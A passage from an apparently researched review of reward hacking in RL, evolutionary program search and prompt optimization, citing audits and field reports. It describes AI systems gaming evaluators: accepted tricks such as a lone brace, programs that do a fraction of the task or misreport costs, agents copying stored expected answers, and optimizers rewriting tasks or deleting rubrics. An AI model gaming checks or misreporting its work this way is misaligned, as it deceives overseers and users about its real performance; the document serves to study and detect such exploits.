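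A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One verifier had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the model's ordinary answers, but on hard problems it was exploited with all three starting models. Its developers had built it from a less accurate model (93.3%), which was exploited with only one. The more accurate verifier accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for its predecessor. Almost no ordinary answers consist of a lone brace, so testing accuracy on them cannot reveal this flaw.

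### When RL fails to find a loophole

Two additional checks show how much exploitation depends on the base rate. In the first, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepts every answer without a boxed final result. The model exploited it from step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In the second, they took the model with no added tricks and trained it against the verifier that accepts a lone brace on 63% of problems. Over 300 steps, only five of its 76,800 answers used one of the 14 tricks, and no exploitation event occurred.

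In the main runs, tricks earned between 234 and 804 rewards before their events. At five uses in 300 steps, the model would need about 14,000 steps to earn 234 rewards, even if the judge accepted every use. RL can therefore make many attempts without making an exploit this rare any more common. One-shot sampling could return the exploit after a single use. If the model used a trick at this rate on a single problem, 76,800 draws, the number of attempts in 300 steps, would include at least one use with a probability of 99%. Best-of-n could then return it if the judge accepted it and no honest answer passed. The experiment has no best-of-n arm.

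Problem difficulty mattered as much as rarity. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, the model exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and never the reverse. The judges accepted 14.7% of tricks on both kinds of problem. But at the start of the runs with exploitable judges, they accepted only 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% for easy ones. An accepted trick on a hard problem therefore scored further above its group's average and received about 2.6 times the advantage. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the gap.

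Training on the legitimate part of a reward can make a model more or less likely to produce an exploit before the exploit itself has earned much reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) artificially biased a judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer contained a certain feature. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model once on general instructions and once on health questions.

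The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, beginning between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the other two the feature was too rare for the model to discover. Among the six, exploitation tended to begin later where good answers were less likely to have the feature, though six runs are too few to establish this relationship. They measured this by dividing the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did, over the first 60 steps. For the bonus on specific words, this ratio was 1.09 on instructions, where exploitation began at step 116, and 0.57 on health questions, where it began at step 460. The relationship probably arises because training on good answers also reinforces the features those answers share.

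A model may also find a bonus but be slow to use it. After onset, use of the rewarded feature grew quickly in every setting except the one with the format bonus. When researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

In the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, the timing of hacking varied even when the loophole and the starting model stayed the same. They used simulations to select four orders in which to present the training problems. In real runs with these orders, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The timing also varied by chance. When they used the median of five real runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. The mathematics experiments all used the same learning rate, number of samples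 and training length, so their simple relation between exposure and timing should need a new fit for other settings.

### When one exploit replaces another

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In six runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second trick took hold after the first, and the judge accepted the second more often in every case. In two of these runs, the first trick was a brace and the second was the phrase "Thought process:". The brace took hold at step 40 in both runs. The phrase took hold at step 50 in one and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the brace in both.

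The group average explains why the brace spreads before the phrase. Early in training, a trick gains if the judge accepts it more often than the model's usual answers, which pass about 22% of the time. Many tricks do, and the one that collects rewards fastest spreads first. Once the brace fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches the brace's own 69%. Only a trick that passes more often than that can then gain, and the phrase passes 86% of the time. Repeated feedback can therefore move a model from the exploit that spreads first to a more reliable one, which selection from an unchanged generator cannot do.

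The model must still be producing the second trick at that point. In one run, the judge accepted a false claim of proof on 90% of problems and the winning trick on 61%. But the model had stopped producing the false claim by the time it could have become more common, so the winning trick remained dominant.

Fine-tuning data can determine which loophole a model exploits even before RL begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model had to build an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and it could edit the files that defined and checked the task. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen examples of hacking before RL always rewrote the checking function to return "True", while a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RL alone changed the target to a number it could reach. Because the models also differed in size, the examples may not be the only reason for the difference. But the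 result is consistent with the mathematics experiments, in which adding a trick to the fine-tuning data raised its base rate and could determine which flaw RL exploited.

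## Audited logs and case reports from evolutionary program search

Evolutionary program search does not change the model's weights, so an exploit can spread only as program text. This makes the exploit easier to trace than one in a trained model. The search saves each program with its parent and score, so a researcher can later rerun any program, find the round in which an exploit first appeared, and count its descendants.

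### Where an exploit enters the loop

AlphaEvolve is not open to inspection, so most published measurements come from similar systems with public code, such as OpenEvolve. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe one round of their OpenEvolve search in detail:

1. The system picks a parent program from its archive, favoring high scores and recent entries.
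2. It writes a prompt that contains the parent and three to five other stored programs, which it chooses for their scores or their variety.
3. A language model replies with an edit, and the system applies it to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a small sample of tests and, if the result is good enough, on a larger one.
5. The archive stores the program if it beats the current occupant of its cell.

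OpenEvolve sorts programs into a grid by length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps only the best program in each cell. It maintains several of these grids, called islands, and copies some programs from one island to the next at regular intervals.

An exploit enters at step 4, when the evaluator gives it a high score, and step 5 makes it permanent. The system can then spread it by choosing it as a parent, showing it to the model as an example while the model edits a different program, or copying it to another island. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents until the rest of the search is practically meaningless. The grid slows this down, because an exploit displaces only the legitimate program in its own cell. But edited copies of the exploit differ in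 length, so they can displace programs in other cells.

Nothing in the basic loop checks the evaluator's results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as returning only top-ranked correct programs to its database, but "correct" can only mean that a program passed the evaluator's checks. Georgiev and colleagues explain that the evaluator is usually deterministic code supplied by the user. A program that exploits a flaw in such an evaluator once will therefore do so every time it is evaluated, and so will any descendant that keeps the relevant lines.

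### An audit of 600 runs

The largest audit of such logs is the token-counting study by Oved and colleagues. Its 600 runs cover five tasks and three search methods: OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. Each method made 40 runs of 200 rounds on each task, or 8,000 proposals. For the control, the researchers sampled 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. GPT-5 mini wrote all the programs, and the same evaluator scored them.

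The two mathematical tasks are packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The other three tasks come from computer systems. One is the transaction scheduling task described earlier. In Cloudcast, a program plans how to broadcast data over a network cheaply, and in PRISM, a program schedules requests to servers that run language models.

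Oved and colleagues audited programs by re-running them and checking directly whether each had done the whole task. They went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if it would beat the best valid one so far, which took about six checks per run instead of 200. They applied the same checks to the independent samples.

On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, both at equal proposals and at equal tokens. The winning program placed only 3 of the 300 transactions, probably by repeating the exploit described earlier, which scheduled one transaction out of 100, over three workloads. It scored about 21,300, while the best valid programs scored about 4,400. When the audit counted only valid programs, AdaEvolve's ratio fell to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's ratio at equal tokens fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because all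 40 of its winners placed every transaction, which left it slightly ahead of the other two methods.

The audit also counted the runs whose own best program was invalid.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs with an invalid best program |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| PRISM | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A broadcast that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
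| Cloudcast | A plan that misreports its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks check the output themselves. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejects any answer with a point outside the permitted area. None of the 240 runs had an invalid winner, which is what one would expect if exploits depend on gaps in the checking code. However, the tasks differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled test of validation.

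Someone who makes many runs and keeps the best program is more likely to end up with an exploit than the rate per run suggests, because choosing among runs is itself a form of best-of-n. At a rate of 3 in 120, the best of 40 runs is an exploit 64% of the time, and at 22 in 120 it almost always is. Oved and colleagues confirm this for PRISM, where the best of the 40 runs would have been invalid under all three methods if they had not filtered out invalid programs. They had done so from the start because the logs recorded how many requests each program answered.

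Running a program again doesn't expose every exploit. Cloudcast's simulator calculates the cost of a plan from a network description that the program submits, so a program that alters the description can deliver all the data and still be billed a fraction of the true price. A second run gives the same false price. The researchers found these programs only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One of them had been EvoX's top result on Cloudcast, and removing it lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05.

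Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found no scheduling exploit among 118 winners, though three Cloudcast winners misreported their price. The numbers are too small to show that Gemini 2.5 Flash is less prone to the scheduling exploit. If both models had the same tendency, all three scheduling exploits would still come from GPT-5 mini about 13% of the time.

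### What the independent samples reveal about feedback

The audit comes close to a direct test of whether feedback makes an exploit more likely, since only one of its two arms had feedback. It falls short because the paper does not report the number of exploits among the 8,000 independent programs.

We can infer some of what the independent pool contained from the ratios. If it had contained a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions, its best score would also have been about 21,300, and the ratio before the audit would have been close to 1 instead of 5.06. So the pool contained no exploit this strong. Its best program was probably valid too, because the ratio for EvoX, whose winners were all valid, was the same before and after the audit. The pool may still have included milder exploits, such as schedules that omitted a few transactions but scored too low to lead.

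Three runs found the exploit in a total of 24,000 proposals, or about once per 8,000. If independent draws produced it at the same rate, a pool of 8,000 would contain none about 37% of the time. The result therefore does not show that feedback helped the loops discover the exploit.

The exploit's spread after discovery is much harder to attribute to chance. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the run's candidates had the score it produced. At a rate of one in 8,000, 200 independent draws would contain 0.025 exploits on average. The increase is more than two-thousandfold, and it came from the archive alone. In all three affected runs, programs using the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive. Oved and colleagues had to drop these runs from the audited comparison, so the user also lost any legitimate progress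 those runs might have made.

In the equal-token comparison, each proposal on this task uses 7.2 times as many tokens as an independent sample. The tokens for 8,000 samples therefore cover only about 1,100 proposals, or fewer than 30 in each of 40 runs. AdaEvolve's ratio was already 5.06 at that budget, so at least one run must have found the exploit within a few dozen rounds. It could have followed a short series of rewarded steps, but not a long one.

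Storing one number per program, the share of transactions it placed, would have answered the question for both arms. Oved and colleagues recommend that developers record such numbers during the search, because re-running programs afterwards is slow and sometimes fails, as it did for seven Cloudcast winners.

### Public and private scores in EvoTrace

A schedule with 297 missing transactions is easy to recognize once someone looks. Chance error is harder to see because the program does the whole job and just happens to suit the test cases, so finding it takes a second set of cases. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) had such a set for part of their data in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*

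Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The runs use OpenEvolve, EvoX, GEPA (the prompt optimizer, here applied to programs) and ShinkaEvolve, an open system designed to need few evaluations. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical. The other ten are programming contest problems from the site AtCoder, with public tests that guided the search and separate private tests. For 30 combinations of framework and problem, the researchers then ran two programs on the private tests, the starting program and the one with the best public score, and compared their results in AtCoder's rating points.

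| Framework | Runs re-scored | Public and private scores both rose | Private score fell by up to 200 points | Private score fell by more than 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The public score rose while the private score fell in nine of the 30 runs. Both scores rose in another nine, and the private score did not change in the remaining 12. By the paper's own counts, three of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems (EvoX on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6), although its text gives the number as two.

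Six of these nine losses were small, between 1 and 69 rating points, and may not matter in practice. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606, so the loss was not inevitable on that problem. On another problem, however, three of the four frameworks lost points, and Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does.

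These results look worse than those for human competitors on Kaggle, but the comparison is loose because the tasks and units differ. The frameworks could have fit the chance errors of the fixed public tests, but the logs give some reason to doubt that this happened on a large scale. On the contest problems, the median chain from the starting program to the final one was four edits long, which leaves little room for hundreds of small chance gains to accumulate. A loss of 1,995 points may instead come from one edit that works on the public cases and fails badly on others, and a one-shot program could fail the same way. EvoTrace has no one-shot arm, so it cannot separate the two causes. The private tests also cannot reveal a flaw in the contest rules, because they share those rules with the public tests.

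Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much a discovery depends on the prompt. They took 36 cases in which a run had reached a new best score, gave a model the identical prompt ten more times, and scored the replies. The replies almost never repeated the original program, yet at the median they recovered 76% of its score. The stored programs in the prompt evidently steer the model toward similar results, which is how an exploit in the archive would recur reliably. But the 76% figure overstates the effect, because the prompt contains the parent program, and a reply that hardly changes the parent keeps most of the parent's score. None of the 36 cases was selected for being an exploit.

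Deleted code also tends to return. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added exactly matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually only a few rounds before. If a user removes an exploit from the archive but leaves the evaluator unchanged, the same lines may well come back and earn the same score.

### Whether the loop earns its risk

How much risk is acceptable depends on how much the loop improves on independent sampling. In Oved and colleagues' main experiment, the improvement after the audit was mostly small. With equal tokens, evolutionary search beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method and was slightly behind in one. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. On that problem, edits to a good program kept producing improvements for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost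 as good as an edit.

These margins are lower bounds. The comparison stopped about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary logs because the independent samples ran out. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while the evolutionary curves were still rising. The margins also depend on the model. On the three systems tasks, evolutionary search beat sampling by an average of 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but had almost no advantage with GPT-5 mini.

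Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached a similar view with other tasks. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines $20 each for nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One baseline, one-shot best-of-n, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. On the Heilbronn problem it was the weakest of the three methods, as it was in Oved and colleagues' study.

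The other baseline is an intermediate case. It generates a batch of programs, picks a random subset of those that ran without failing, and shows them to the model as it writes the next batch. Earlier programs therefore influence later ones, but scores are used only to choose the final winner. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. If that result holds more widely, much of the benefit of iteration comes from building on earlier programs and not from favoring those with the highest scores. In a loop that ignores scores when it chooses parents, an exploit such as the program with 3 of 300 transactions would still win at the end, but it would be no more likely than any other program to pass on its code. Gideoni and colleagues did not test this.

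Their evidence has limits. Each mathematical problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run because of the cost. On one geometric problem, the two baselines reached 438 points and ShinkaEvolve 402, but AlphaEvolve found 593 with an unknown but probably much larger budget, so a long search can produce better results. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten AtCoder problems, with 50 programs per method, but these were public scores, which EvoTrace shows can be misleading on such problems.

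Chance error also affects independent sampling. In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues used each method to design a scaffold, a program that combines several calls to a language model, to answer questions from a mathematics competition. They chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 questions, averaged over three evaluations. On the 2025 questions, the chosen scaffolds from both evolutionary search and independent sampling lost more than 10 percentage points, while a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote lost only about 5. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times each, the scores on the 2024 questions also fell, and ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable. This is the optimizer's curse, from choosing among about 50 or 60 candidates with noisy scores, and feedback did not noticeably worsen it.

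A loop also tends to make most of its gains before the later rounds. On the mathematical tasks in EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numerical constants, using 24 evaluations each. This matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. Stopping early and tuning the constants therefore loses little on such tasks, and it gives the loop fewer chances to find an exploit. Tuning against the same flawed evaluator is also risky, but it cannot rewrite the program's logic.

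### Case reports

Case reports show that a particular exploit can occur, but not how often it does. People write up the exploits they notice, and few report how many runs they inspected.

Several reports come from users of AlphaEvolve. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) developed an interface for the system with experts inside Google DeepMind, then studied 11 outside mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. In the work with the internal experts, they observed programs that got falsely high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, so these programs exploited it only through their output. In other runs, scores crept upward by chance without real progress.

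Finding such exploits by reading the programs takes a lot of work. A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, and Bäuerle and colleagues see little value in showing them all to a person. Users instead learned how the system behaved and revised their problem statements and evaluators over many experiments. The interface now includes an agent that checks an evaluator for known weaknesses before a long run begins. *ThetaEvolve* states that the user must design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand.

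*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve for safety research, to search for better designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers had to fix problems in the search environment, including unintentional reward hacking. The evolved designs also improved less on the test metrics than their progress during the search had suggested. The paper still recommends such searches for safety problems that can be expressed as a number to optimize, but warns that building a sound environment takes a lot of work.

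Poudel and colleagues report the most detailed case, which comes from their own search. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to discard. The researchers used OpenEvolve to write such policies and scored them by how well the model still answered questions about long texts.

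In a set of four 500-round runs, two produced eviction policies that discarded none of the cache, although they were supposed to discard 88% of it. Both scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model without eviction. The original code sorted the tokens by importance and returned the last *k*, where *k* was the number it was allowed to keep. An edit had deleted the few characters that selected the last *k*, so the function returned every token. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but did not count the tokens returned. When the researchers restored the missing characters, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the paper's main policy.

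The low corrected scores suggest that an exploit can also let the rest of the program deteriorate. Once a policy keeps every token, its formula for ranking them no longer affects the score, so later edits can ruin the formula without being selected against. Fixing only the exploit may therefore leave a user with a program that later rounds have made worse, or at least never improved.

This exploit needed only one small deletion, so it did not depend on partial credit. Feedback did affect which programs the search kept. In a longer run of 1,500 rounds, the best program at round 1,073 was an honest policy that scored 90.7, close to the best score Poudel and colleagues had obtained by other means. By round 1,264, a program with the same deletion had replaced it as the run's best, with a score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the honest policy. Poudel and colleagues recovered the honest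 policy from the saved records and reported its result instead. A user who looked only at the run's final best program would have received a policy that saved no memory.

In that run, the model deleted code outside the region it was supposed to edit. Comments in the code marked the editable region, and the researchers had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced it. But the standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the code that applied the edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. The researchers' main fix was to the evaluator, which now checks at every stage that a policy of this type returns exactly the permitted number of distinct tokens. It rejects violations as invalid output instead of giving them a low score, so they can't enter the archive and become parents.

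## Reports and tests from automated prompt optimization

Unlike an evolved program, an optimized prompt is placed before every later input, so wording that exploits the evaluator can also affect outputs the evaluator never scores.

### How GEPA picks a prompt to revise

GEPA, an optimizer by Agrawal and colleagues, runs the loop described earlier. It tests a prompt, rewrites it based on the results, and keeps the new version if it scores better. It splits its training examples into a feedback set and a validation set. The language model that rewrites the prompt reads the content of the feedback examples, but GEPA uses the validation examples only to score prompts.

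GEPA chooses which prompt to revise by comparing scores on individual validation examples, rather than always taking the prompt with the best average. It keeps each prompt that has the highest score on at least one example, then drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. It picks at random from the rest, favoring prompts that have the highest score on more examples. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3, this method raised the average test score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it by only 6.1. On the instruction-following benchmark, always revising the best-average prompt led to a final prompt that scored 30.4%, compared with 36.9% for the original.

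GEPA's rule should keep a prompt that exploits the evaluator from displacing prompts that don't, as long as those score best on other examples. But it should also let the exploiting prompt remain a possible parent, even if its exploit wins on only one example.

### What written feedback adds

Suppose a judge checks a contract review against five equally weighted criteria and returns 0.6. The score shows that the review failed two criteria, but not which two. To find out, the optimizer would have to change the prompt and test it again, probably several times. If the judge also comments that the explanation never mentions automatic renewal, the comment identifies a failed criterion and provides some words that would satisfy it. The optimizer could then tell the agent to look for renewal terms, or to mention them in every explanation whether or not they matter.

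Written feedback can therefore replace a lot of trial and error. On four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues' optimizer, GEPA, needed 6 to 179 runs on feedback examples to match the best validation score of GRPO, which was given 24,000 runs. These counts leave out GEPA's validation runs, which make up most of its total but give the language model nothing to read. Nothing in the method prevents GEPA from learning to exploit its evaluator with similarly few runs.

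### Why an exploit in a prompt spreads

Best-of-n uses the evaluator every time it returns an output, so removing the evaluator stops the selection and its bias toward exploits. An optimized prompt, however, keeps its effect after the evaluator is removed.

Prompt optimization also favors exploits that work widely, because it ranks prompts by their results on many examples. In a suite of 47 cases, a trick that fixes one failing case adds about two percentage points to the pass rate, while a phrase that the judge rewards in every answer could add dozens. The exploits most likely to be selected are therefore the ones that will affect the most outputs later.

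Exploits in prompts may also transfer to other models, because an instruction to use words that a judge scores highly doesn't depend on one model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3 and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9 points, but they did not test whether exploits transfer in the same way.

Reading the prompt is only a partial safeguard. The same researchers reversed GEPA's objective to make it search for harmful prompts. It found one that added a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. This prompt reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, an effect few readers would predict from the prompt's text.

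### A field report from contract review and code assessment

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of prompt optimization in production across ten evaluation suites, nine for legal and commercial documents and one for code quality. The vocabulary example in Wahi's theoretical paper comes from this report, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it.

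In one early prototype, a language model rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. The failure went as follows:

1. The optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder.
2. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose that contained none of the expected rating fields.
3. The program that read the ratings caught the resulting errors and silently entered a 3 for every quality.
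4. The mean absolute error, the average distance from the human ratings, improved from 0.96 to 0.92.
5. The selection rule promoted the prompt without a rubric as the winner.

For example, suppose the human ratings of four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives 4, 5, 3 and 5. The lenient judge has a mean error of 1.25, while a judge that always answers 3 has a mean error of only 0.5, because 3 is near the middle of the human ratings. Yet the constant answer contains no information about the code. Treating a missing rating as a failure would have closed this loophole.

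Feedback probably did little to help the optimizer find this exploit, which took a single edit and gave no partial credit. The placeholder read "[...Core Rubrics...]", which resembles the shorthand language models use when they abbreviate text they should repeat in full, so the edit may have begun as a slip. One-shot selection among many rewritten prompts could have made the same mistake. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the exploit, but a table in the same paper lists it as rejected by automatic checks.

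The vocabulary exploit described earlier was more systematic. The optimizer told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms, and the pass rate on explanations rose by 57 points with no gain in precision. The initial pass rate may have been too low, however, since in another case the judge failed a correct explanation only because it lacked a standard phrase. The paper gives no human ratings of the explanations, which would show how much of the rise was false.

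Errors in the reference answers can have similar effects. A faulty data pipeline labeled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked it as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

Wahi concludes that a loop moves toward an evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. In the tax case, the labels gave the loop an error to follow. In the vocabulary case, Wahi argues, the optimizer found the judge's weakness without being directed to it. But the model that diagnoses failures in this system reads the judge's verdicts on failed cases, which may have revealed the missing phrases.

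Another exploit in the report needed no optimization. Agents with access to files found stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on all six affected suites, compared with between 35.3% and 88.9% without the files. One-shot sampling would not protect against an exploit that agents use this readily.

### Tuning the judge

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge. A prompt tuned on 15 directories of code agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. A prompt whose true agreement rate is 51.9% would match the ratings on at least 12 of 15 directories (80%) about 2.5% of the time. If an optimizer tried 20 such prompts with independent errors, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. Choosing the best-scoring prompt can therefore produce a gap this large, as the optimizer's curse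 predicts.

A change in raters could also explain the drop. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model calibrated on their ratings rated the rest. The tuning set was probably the 15 directories the engineers rated, in which case the wider test changed the source of the ratings as well as the code.

Four rounds of changes to the rubric failed to raise agreement above its starting level of 46.3%. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi infers that a constraint on the output works better than advice about what to value. The inference is tentative because the rise was from 23 matches to 28 on 54 directories, in single runs.

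### Wahi's safeguards

The resulting system, PROCTOR, separates proposing changes from applying them. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of the three can open files or use tools. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved edits, subject to fixed checks that the Teacher can't overrule. The checks normally reject any edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. On suites with at least 20 cases, the coordinator also withholds some cases from the other models.

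Some suites also contain a canary, a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came from a faulty test that required the agent to report an ordinary period as a fatal violation. Only agents that had read the stored answers passed it. A canary would not detect the vocabulary exploit, which needs no access to the answers.

Over roughly 50 iterations, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and the Teacher's review, and were caught only when retesting showed a lower pass rate, in one case a drop from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also points out a feedback loop inside the safeguards. After a rejection, the drafting model sees the Teacher's objections and tries again, up to three times, so a draft that eventually passes may satisfy the Teacher without being any better.

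On the largest suite, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 withheld ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalization. But the withheld gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often shifts the result by one case.

The field report has a single author and covers one family of models. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from one run, and outsiders cannot rerun the systems. Wahi recorded failures as they came up, so the catalog gives no estimate of how common they are. The report also lacks a one-shot control, in which a model writes the same number of prompts without learning how earlier ones scored. It shows that optimization loops retain exploits, but not how many of them depended on feedback.

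### Counting altered instructions

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) counted one type of exploit. They ran two optimizers for 15 rounds each on 148 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism. PrefPO, their own method, compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the one that loses.

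Some optimized prompts changed the task to make the check easier to pass. For example, TextGrad replaced "at least 50" sentences with "exactly 65". A language-model judge flagged such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. The two methods performed about equally well, with prompts that passed the checks on all 20 test runs for 84.5% of tasks with TextGrad and 82.4% with PrefPO.

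The judge flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched. If its false positive rate was the same elsewhere and it missed no real cases, the true figures would be about 84% and 28%. Some of these cases are debatable, since 65 sentences do satisfy a request for at least 50, but the changed prompt harms the user by forbidding answers they would have accepted.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that changes build up less in PrefPO because it does not keep refining a single prompt. That would fit the idea that accumulated feedback promotes exploitation, but the two methods also use different kinds of feedback. The researchers were testing their own method and did not report how the rate changed from round to round.

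### Separating the topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an optimizer's gain carries over to new topics. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The evaluator gives zero for a wrong answer. Otherwise it scores the citations, mainly on whether the links work and whether the sources are relevant and support the claims. Language models make most of these judgments.

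The researchers used GEPA with 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one set. They ran the optimization three times with different random seeds.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the original prompt scored 0.702 on the test tasks in the first run. All three test gains are statistically significant and average 0.107, about half the average validation gain. The loop therefore produced a real improvement as measured by the evaluator, but the validation gains overstated it.

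By word count, about half of the winning prompt in the first run consisted of training questions with their answers and sources, but this memorized material did not earn extra reward. Lumer and colleagues tested this by scoring the prompt on the 24 training questions themselves. The gain was 0.090, close to the 0.079 on new topics. On new questions about the training topics, the prompt gained 0.071 where it had memorized answers from the topic and 0.154 where it had not.

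The result may not carry over to harder questions. The agent already answered 92% of the training questions correctly with the original prompt, so an answer key could improve its score only slightly. Lumer and colleagues expect more pressure to memorize in narrow domains where the same facts recur.

The researchers attribute the inflated validation gain mainly to choosing a winner on 24 noisy tasks, and their figures make this plausible. The change in score has a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The first run produced six revised prompts. If all six were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.08 better than it was. The actual gap was 0.123, and the remaining 0.04 is well within chance variation. They did not test the explanation directly by repeating the optimization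 with a larger validation set.

The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. By default, the optimizer received a separate score for each quality of the citations, along with the judge's reasons for the weakest ones. In the other version, it received only the total score. On 120 test tasks, the average gain was 0.075 with detailed feedback and −0.021 with the total alone. The gap between validation and test gains was 0.043 with detailed feedback and 0.061 without it. In this experiment, detailed feedback helped the optimizer learn useful rules and did not visibly increase overfitting, but with only two runs per version, the size of these effects is uncertain.

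Separating topics removes the benefit of memorized answers and of luck on particular tasks, but it can't expose a bias that the judge applies to every topic. To check for such a bias, Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 test tasks with a judge from another company. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. This is evidence against a bias specific to one company's models, though 12 tasks are few and the judges could still share a bias.

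### Training on wrong answers

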